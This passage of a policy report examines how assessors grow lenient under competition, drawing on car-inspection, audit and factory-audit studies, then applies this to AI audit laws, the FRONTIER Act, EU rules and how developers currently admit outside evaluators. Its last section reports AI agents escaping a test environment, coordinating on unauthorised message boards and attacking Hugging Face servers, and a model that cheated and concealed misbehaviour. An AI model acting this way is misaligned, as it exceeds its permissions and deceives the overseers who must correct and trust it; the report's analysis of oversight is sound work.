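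State officials inspected about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the drivers, which provided a benchmark for results at private garages. Allowing for differences between vehicles, Hubbard estimated that inspectors at private garages cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since owners can have cars repaired before a test. But there was no gap for newer cars tested at dealerships. Warranties covered their repairs, so the owners had little to lose from a failure, and the inspectors apparently weren't lenient.

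Hubbard also found that chain stores failed more cars than independent garages did, and that firms with many inspectors failed more than those with few. An inspector in a large firm gains less personally from a satisfied customer.

In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) followed drivers in Fresno, California, to find out what motivated the garages that tested their cars. The data cover 7,519 cars tested at 29 neighbouring firms in late 1992. Hubbard could match about a third of the cars to a test two years earlier. Among owners who used one of these firms both times, 72% of those who had passed the first test returned to the same firm, compared with 56% of those who had failed.

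Other things being equal, customers were 30% more likely to choose a firm that had passed them than one that had failed them. They also tended to avoid firms with high failure rates, even though the state didn't publish the rates. Hubbard calculated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm about $98 a month in inspection revenue, roughly what it earned from three tests.

Owners might also have gone to a different kind of garage because a failed test showed them that their cars were in poor condition. Hubbard tested this explanation and rejected it. But the garages were unusually close together, each with a competitor within half a mile, so customers elsewhere may have found it harder to switch.

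### How much each extra station matters

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, measured how nearby competitors affected vehicle emissions testing in New York State. They used 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010, and counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one. The state set the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price.

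After controlling for the area and the car's model, age and mileage, each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so this amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times as much effect.

The effect is small, but Bennett and colleagues checked in several ways whether it came from leniency. Some stations, owned by organisations such as police forces and universities, tested only their owners' vehicles and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. Competition also had almost no effect on luxury cars' results, and the owners of these cars seldom switched stations.

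The most convincing evidence comes from comparing cars on which cheating was easier with cars on which it was harder. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but the computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could still take the test with two incomplete self-checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made cheating harder. An extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and hardly at all for the newer ones. If competition had only attracted cleaner cars or better mechanics, the effect should not have disappeared at the model year when the limit changed.

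Pass rates at the fleet stations, however, fell where there were more stations nearby, so cars in those areas may differ in ways the analysis doesn't account for. If they are generally dirtier, the true effect of competition could be larger than the estimate.

New stations reacted to competition more strongly than established ones. The new stations had few regular customers and poor odds of survival, and couldn't offer an introductory price. This matters for the Department of Education's plan to bring in new accreditors, and for AI laws that would license new verifiers. A new provider may bring better methods, but it also has the most to gain from pleasing its first clients.

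Vehicle inspectors remained lenient after a state tightened its emission standards. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that immediately after the change, more than half of the cars it should have newly put at risk of failing still passed.

### The step from one assessor to two

The small effect in New York may reflect how much competition its stations already faced. Chile offers a better test because the government decides how many inspection firms each area may have, and about half of the local markets outside Santiago had only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies 13 markets where the government let in another firm between 2015 and 2024. It compares results for the same car and station before and after the competitor arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years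 old. Markets without a new entrant were the control group.

A new competitor raised a car's chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing station by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to 95%, which halved the failure rate. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because the existing firm wanted a reputation for easy passes before its customers had a choice. The increase was largest where the existing firm had been a monopoly, and further competitors had little additional effect.

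Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete, and found almost no effect. This result supports their explanation that the American studies covered markets where most of the damage had already occurred.

The higher pass rates seem to have worsened air quality. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in markets with a new competitor. This estimate is less certain than the finding on pass rates, because the government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles had grown, and more vehicles would also produce more pollution. Traffic growth can't easily explain why the same car became more likely to pass at the same station.

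Chilean inspection stations became lenient despite two common safeguards. They could not repair cars or sell parts, so they had no other business with the drivers they assessed. Officials also made frequent unannounced visits, and the government rotated those officials to stop them from getting too close to the stations. Drivers had a personal stake in whether their brakes worked, yet pass rates rose as much for safety checks as for emissions. Accidents did not increase, possibly because drivers still learned about the faults and fixed them later.

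In their April 2026 draft, Barahona and colleagues argued that the problem was so severe that only a single firm in each market could solve it. The later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), says only that a single firm "proves effective in reducing approval rates". This weaker claim is easier to defend because the evidence comes from only 13 markets in one country.

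### Would another auditor have been kinder?

Companies can change auditors for many reasons, so a list of switches is weak evidence of shopping. Comparing the opinions companies receive afterwards can be even more misleading, because companies that switch are often in worse financial shape. Suppose 30% of companies that switch then receive an unfavourable opinion, compared with 10% of those that stay. If 45% of the companies that switched would have received an unfavourable opinion by staying, switching reduced their risk by a third, even though their rate is still higher than that of the companies that stayed.

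Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, tackled this problem by estimating what would have happened if each British company had made the opposite choice. The method starts with a statistical model of how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on a company's circumstances and on whether it changed auditor. For each company, the model then gives two probabilities, and the difference between them is

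gain from switching = chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stays − chance if it switches.

If companies are shopping for auditors, those that would gain more from a new auditor should be more likely to switch, and those that would do worse should stay. Testing for this pattern can therefore detect a company that keeps a lenient auditor because any other would be stricter, which counting switches would miss. Lennox found that British companies shopped successfully.

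Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to US companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. By that estimate, treating every dismissal as shopping would exaggerate the problem about sixfold. The dismissals attributed to shopping came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, which fits the theory because managers usually have a better idea by then of what the auditor will say.

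These estimates depend on how well the model predicts an opinion that no auditor ever gave. A company whose managers know of good news that is not yet in its accounts might change auditor for an unrelated reason and then receive a clean opinion that the model did not predict. A more favourable opinion may also be correct, since the old auditor may have been too harsh. Lennox's method can identify companies that seem to have chosen the more favourable auditor, but finding out which auditor was right would require a re-check.

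Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied the same method to many years of Spanish data. They also found that companies shopped successfully by switching audit firms. They found no sign that companies did so by changing the partner in charge within the same firm, although earlier research had found this in China. The method has now produced similar results on switching firms in three countries, but what makes shopping possible within a firm seems to vary.

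### Who pays for a factory audit

Large brands often require their supplier factories to pass an audit against a code of conduct. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compares the two arrangements using nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers around the world.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, according to a summary of the study by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021). They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male. An earlier account, *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), presented these results as evidence that social factors, as well as money, influence auditors.

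The result on payment is consistent with auditors favouring whoever pays them. But brands may pay for audits of the suppliers they trust least, and those factories could have more violations. The result on repeat visits could also arise because factories fixed what the team found last time. A count of reported violations also can't show how many the auditors missed.

Conflicts of interest explain the findings on training and experience less well. An inexperienced auditor has no obvious reason to be more loyal to a factory, and probably overlooks more problems. Assurance can therefore be too generous even when nobody intends it, and changing who pays the auditor would not correct that part of the error.

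### What AI assurance has in common with these markets

| Market | Who usually picks the assessor | Typical client | How a lenient verdict comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | The company | One of many companies | The company defaults, often years later |
| CDOs | The arranging bank | A large bank with repeat business | Losses or downgrades |
| Car inspection | The driver, unless an area has one station | One of thousands of drivers | An official re-check or undercover test |
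| Company accounts | The company | One of many companies | The company fails or corrects its accounts |
| Factory audits | The brand or the factory | A supplier to large brands | A later audit, an accident or a complaint |
| Frontier AI | The developer | One of a handful of large developers | An incident or a re-check, or perhaps never |

Competition most clearly lowered standards in vehicle inspection, where the client wanted a pass and hardly anyone else could tell whether the car deserved it. The evidence from corporate ratings is weaker because researchers disagree about it. Competition improved accuracy among equity analysts, whose users indirectly paid for their work and soon found out if it was wrong. An AI developer's customers could sometimes provide a similar check for ordinary faults, such as unreliable software, but they are much less able to judge whether an evaluator missed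 a rare and catastrophic danger.

There is less evidence that reputation or liability kept assessors honest. Becker and Milbourn's research suggests that Moody's and S&P rated companies more accurately when they had less competition, and the profits from a good reputation may explain why. Distressed American companies that shop for auditors tend to end up with smaller ones, which is consistent with larger firms fearing lawsuits, but none of these studies compares assessors that could be sued with similar ones that could not.

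The threat of losing a licence did not stop competition from making New York's vehicle inspection stations more lenient. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

CDO ratings are probably the closest match to frontier AI assurance. A few large clients brought repeat business, the products were complex, and each agency relied on its own methods and judgement. Clients could also pass information from one agency to another. A developer that commissions two AI evaluators could easily do the same, so their agreement about a model may provide less reassurance than it seems to, unless each reached its conclusion without knowing what the other would say.

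New York's inspection stations show that a fixed fee does not make an assessor independent. Drivers paid a price set by the state, but a station could still win their future business by being lenient. An AI evaluator that hopes to be hired again has the same incentive. Chile's ban on repairs by inspection stations suggests that stopping evaluators from selling other services to developers would not be enough either.

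Precise tests helped in New York, where competition had little effect on the cars whose results were hardest to manipulate. AI evaluation is far less precise, because evaluators decide how hard to push a model, which prompts and tools to use, and when to stop. Developers and evaluators could agree on tighter procedures for some dangers, but the cars that passed immediately under stricter limits suggest that a fixed test is also easier to prepare for.

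If Chile is a good guide, most of the harm from competition comes from adding a second assessor. AI developers already have several evaluators to choose from, so licensing a few more might increase leniency only slightly, and cutting the number from six to three might achieve little. Having a single evaluator would end shopping, but that evaluator would have less reason to improve its methods. This matters little in car inspection, where the procedure is standard, but could matter a lot in AI, where the methods are still immature. The developers that grant the evaluator access could also still capture it.

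AI assurance may also have the skill problem found in factory audits. The field is young, so few evaluators have long experience, and the models they test keep changing.

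## How much choice AI audit laws and bills leave to developers

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have an outside audit every year. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require a similar audit nationally and add a second check for the largest developers, by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The developer picks its own assessor for all three checks, and the provisions that create them contain no rules on how assessors are assigned, rotated or dismissed. How easily a developer could shop for a lenient assessor therefore depends on other details, such as who receives a bad report and when.

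### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which require developers to publish safety information and report incidents but not to hire an auditor. The Illinois audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

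The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules don't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again, which was enough to make New York's inspection stations lenient. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that sells the developer consulting services has one. The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on it, but the law doesn't disqualify those people.

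The audit provisions don't create a licence for auditors. An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. In practice the developer will be the first to judge whether a candidate qualifies. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. That may change by 2028, but auditors can't be held to generally accepted standards before such standards exist.

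The developer also writes much of the standard. Its safety framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally, but the developer decides where the thresholds lie and what it will do when a model crosses them. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, one of which is to follow its own framework. The developer may change a promise in the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer under this law has less need of a lenient assessor than a college does, because a college can't rewrite its accreditor's standards. The Illinois law also uses the substantial compliance test that the Department of Education refused to accept from ACICS.

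Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain each kind of redaction and keep the redacted text for five years. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain the full report, because it exempted any unredacted copy in their possession from freedom of information requests. But the audit provisions give them no power to demand one. The attorney general might get the full text through a lawsuit, though redactions could make it harder to identify grounds for one.

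Developers had some influence on these terms. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Clearer qualifications probably made the audit stronger, because they make it harder to hire an incompetent auditor, but the secrecy rules make the audit harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law, which could reflect a sincere wish for outside checks, relief that they would choose the auditors, or both.

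### The federal compliance audit

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). OpenAI had by then backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

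The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require annual compliance audits of "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. It would therefore cover some companies that Illinois doesn't, such as a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $100 million over three years.

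Much of the wording is identical to the Illinois law's. The developer hires and pays the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. As in Illinois, the auditor reports on substantial compliance and needs no licence.

There are two important differences. First, federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer would have less freedom to write a framework that is easy to meet. Second, a developer that redacted a published document would also have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system. The drafting is inconsistent, because another clause gives the Under Secretary access on request only to a redacted version of the audit report. If the broader duty prevails, the federal government would see the redacted material, which Illinois has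 no clear right to see.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits. If Congress passed it in this form, Illinois probably could not enforce its own audit requirement. States could still set terms for the AI systems they buy, so Illinois might still be able to ask its suppliers for an audit.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

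A "very large" developer, one above the $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending thresholds, would need both the compliance audit and an IVO. The compliance auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, while the IVO assesses whether those promises and the developer's practices are good enough.

An organisation applying for an IVO licence would submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the meaning of independence largely to regulations. Independence will be difficult to define for organisations that may get nearly all their income from a few AI developers.

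The developer would choose among the licensed IVOs. The bill bans fees that depend on results for the compliance auditor, who performs the less demanding of the two checks, but the section on IVOs doesn't repeat the ban. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing IVOs' funding, and those rules could include such a ban.

An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% would calculate an expected loss of $20 billion and pass the developer, while one that puts it at 10% would calculate a loss of $100 billion and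 fail it. Both estimates could be honest, since there is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. The IVOs could also disagree about the benefits. Competent assessors will often differ on such a test, so developers can look for one likely to pass them.

The bill is much stronger on what happens to a finished report. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done, or intended to do, about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether this was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to pass that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Federal and participating state officials could challenge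 redactions they thought too broad.

Reporting to both at once comes close to the disclosure rule that Bolton and colleagues proposed for credit ratings. A developer couldn't commission an assessment, read it and hide it. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on what it could examine, so the report would give some sign that a developer had narrowed the scope. But the reporting requirement applies only to completed reports, and the developer may learn the likely verdict long before the IVO finishes.

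The Under Secretary could order an additional assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These re-checks could expose a lenient verifier, but the bill sets no minimum number of them and does not specify who would choose the second assessor. The Under Secretary may either require the developer to obtain an assessment or require a licensed IVO to prepare one. A re-check would reveal little if the developer chose the assessor or if the same IVO checked its own work. Requiring an IVO to prepare the assessment is more promising, because the wording of that option seems broad enough to let the government assign the re-check to a different IVO.

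Under the bill, an adverse assessment would not in itself bring a penalty. Developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day if they failed to retain an IVO, refused it access or didn't file the required responses, but falling short of acceptable mitigation would not be an offence. A developer that receives recommendations would have to say what it intends to do about them but would not have to adopt them. Regulations could go further, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

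A developer would gain less from a lenient IVO than a college gains from a lenient accreditor, because it wouldn't automatically lose anything comparable to federal student aid if the verdict were bad. It would still have reasons to avoid a bad verdict, since customers and investors would read the summary and someone later harmed by the model might use the report in court.

The 74-page bill has no rules for assigning IVOs to developers, limiting how long they may work together or controlling when developers switch IVOs. The Under Secretary could probably fill some of these gaps, because the bill authorises any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. Developers would then have a strong interest in the content of those rules, and the agency writing them would be open to the pressures that Laffont and Tirole describe.

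Congress would get a yearly report from its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and threats to their independence. The first report would be due within a year of the law's enactment, but very large developers would have at least a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed before they needed to hire one. The first report would therefore describe a market that hardly existed. Later reports would be more useful if they examined which developers changed IVO and whether the new IVO's verdict was more favourable, but the bill doesn't require this.

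### Immunity for IVOs

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from all federal and state claims for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except claims for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The definition of that term comes from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other products during public health emergencies, and even gross carelessness would not meet it.

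The exception is narrow. Plaintiffs would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the applicable regulations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Plaintiffs also couldn't obtain an IVO's internal documents, which would usually be the best evidence of what it knew, until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such request.

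There is no exception for property damage. If an IVO deliberately approved inadequate safeguards and the model carried out a cyberattack that caused $10 billion of damage but injured nobody, the victims could not recover anything from the IVO.

The section on IVOs also sets no fine for them. It forbids knowing misrepresentation, but its civil penalties apply to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence, and its staff might face prosecution under general laws against lying to the federal government. An IVO that was lenient but not dishonest would risk only its licence and reputation. Because each IVO would have only a few clients, honesty might be in its financial interest only if it faced the threat of heavy damages, and the immunity would remove most of that threat.

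There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A firm with $20 million in annual fees could not pay for that, and might not find an insurer willing to. Without protection, careful organisations might refuse the work and leave it to those with few assets to lose. Damages beyond what a firm owns also add no deterrence, so removing them does little harm.

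But this argument supports a cap on damages better than it supports near-complete immunity. An IVO that stood to lose several years' fees for gross negligence would still have a strong reason to be careful, and an insurer could price a loss of that size. The bill's approach is almost the reverse of the mandatory insurance that AI Frontiers proposes. It also, oddly, gives near-complete immunity to the licensed IVO, whose judgement matters more, and none to the unlicensed compliance auditor.

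### New York, California and Connecticut

The Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in its definitions and structure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The audit is one of its main additions. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also contained an audit clause, but legislators removed it.

Technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act and stood to benefit from the clause's removal. It is plausible that they were responsible, but this doesn't establish who asked for the change or why legislators agreed. Opposition to the whole bill is weak evidence of opposition to any one clause. Two of the leading developers also supported an Illinois law that includes an audit requirement, so they may have changed their minds or objected to something else in the New York bill.

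California's SB 813, which failed, would have given developers a much stronger reason to shop for a lenient certifier. In its original version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and developers could have used the certificates as a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certificate from the most lenient approved body would have provided the same defence as one from the strictest. The FRONTIER Act gives legal protection to the assessor, and a good report gives the developer no comparable defence.

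Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five approved verification organisations from July 2027. The limit would help the state monitor each one closely. Chile's experience suggests it would do less to stop them competing on leniency, because most of the damage from competition there came when a second inspection station opened.

### Outside assessors under EU law

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities designate private assessors called notified bodies. These bodies mainly assess certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people by face or other physical features. Most other high-risk systems need only an internal check by the company that makes them. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most systems.

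Under the EU AI Act, a company can usually choose any suitable notified body, and it pays the fee. But the Act has two rules against auditor shopping that the American laws and bills lack. A company must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. These rules make it hard for a company to try several bodies and keep the best result, though it can still choose the one it expects to be most lenient.

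Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose AI. Its obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for any model that poses systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

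Nobody licenses these evaluators. The developer selects them, but must explain its choice to the Commission's AI Office and provide any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain that too. In some circumstances, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on evaluators the developer chose.

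### When a developer expects a bad report

The three American checks differ mainly in who licenses the assessor and who sees its findings.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the provider? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from a licensed group |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result | Not specified, but presumably the developer |
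| Who licenses it? | Nobody | Nobody | The Under Secretary |
| Who gets the full report? | The developer | The developer and probably the Under Secretary | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| May the client dismiss it? | No restriction in the audit provisions | No restriction | No restriction |
| Must the client say why? | No such duty in the audit provisions | No | No |

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and a very large developer retains its first IVO in January. In May the lead assessor mentions that the developer's safeguards against cyberattacks look inadequate. The report is due by the end of June. The developer has at least four lawful options:

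1. It can improve the safeguards, or show the IVO evidence that they work better than it thinks.
2. It can ask to discuss a draft and argue for softer conclusions. The final report must reach the government and the developer together, but the bill doesn't prevent them from talking about it first.
3. It can accept the report, publish it with redactions, promise improvements and hire a different IVO for the next one.
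4. It can replace the IVO in May.

The fourth option is the most worrying. The developer would need another licensed IVO ready to start, because a gap could cost it up to $1 million a day. But it wouldn't have to notify anyone of the dismissal or give a reason, and the first IVO would no longer have to file a report. The bill's six-month deadline applies to the IVO, so the new IVO could argue that it had until November. By then the developer might have fixed the problem or found an assessor that didn't consider it a problem.

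The dismissed IVO could still refer a violation of the bill's IVO rules to the Attorney General, for instance if the developer had denied it access. If it had concluded before leaving that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Neither provision would cover weak safeguards that posed no imminent danger. The bill would also require an IVO to report within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable assessment was no longer valid, but here there is no earlier assessment. The Under Secretary could order an additional assessment if someone in the department knew of a reason to.

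Replacing an auditor would be easier still under the Illinois law. The developer could hire any competent firm without a financial interest, even one unknown to the state. It has 30 days to publish the audit report after receiving it, so if it dismissed the auditor before receiving a report, it would have nothing to publish, though it would still need to complete an audit with another firm. The law also allows developers to stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents, so the dismissed firm might leave with little evidence of what it had found. The federal compliance audit has the same weaknesses.

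Colleges and listed companies have less freedom to switch than AI developers would have under either American text. Even under the Department of Education's lenient new rule, a college that changes accreditor must submit its earlier records and show a reasonable cause. A company listed on a US stock exchange that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Neither American text would place an equivalent duty on an AI developer, although its reasons for changing auditor might matter more to the public.

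New York and California do not require developers to have an auditor, so a developer can end a voluntary evaluation whenever its contract allows, subject to any promises in its published framework.

A developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice could also change evaluators, but would have to justify the new choice to the AI Office. It might still avoid handing over the first evaluator's findings by ending the evaluation before the evaluator wrote a report. Similarly, notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse, but a company that expects a refusal can try to withdraw its application first.

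## How AI developers choose, pay and admit evaluators today

Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028 and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so American developers largely decide which evaluators to invite, what to show them and how much the public may learn. They have offered evaluators more since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), but the terms evaluators have since published are much narrower.

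### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR, a nonprofit that seeks donations, took no payment from Anthropic for a long assessment in autumn 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give it free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and METR spent most of them on data analysis. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment. Transluce, another nonprofit, takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

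Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developer's intentions. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Its income from developers is hard to establish. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors cash or free model use, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. It didn't name those that decline.

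Commercial firms do some of the work too. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has joined OpenAI's latest programme. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run on public money. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits their tests with concrete improvements to its systems. But these institutes also need the developer's cooperation. In April 2026 the UK institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

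Fees are therefore a smaller problem in AI evaluation than in credit ratings or car inspection, at least for the evaluators that refuse them. But all evaluators need developers to give them access.

### What evaluators saw in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic was unusually deep. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

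Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), Anthropic also narrowed the scope partway through by removing a check on how it allocated its computing power, which the contract had included.

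Even so, METR told the public something that Anthropic had not. In its August Risk Report on the dangers its models pose, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also called exceeding two plausible. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

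The main limit on the Hugging Face investigation was its scope. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Redwood Research explains that it excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using such boards since May. Beyond these limits, OpenAI redacted little that mattered to the conclusions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

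When METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, agents were already using the unauthorised boards. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because it reasoned that a company that catches and reports such conduct would probably catch worse. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew about the boards in June, so their use is not evidence that it hid anything. But METR's conclusion depended on which incidents OpenAI had found and chosen to share.

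In November OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as "embedded" assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The agreements' other terms vary.

| Assessment | Access | What the public report may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews, internal data and the private Risk Report | Any non-public information that Anthropic redacts |
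| METR at OpenAI, August | Six days, agents' behaviour and reasoning | Information that OpenAI redacts, and everything outside the agreed scope |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Four months for a team of six, selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

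### How Anthropic selects a reviewer

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, sets out how outsiders review these reports:

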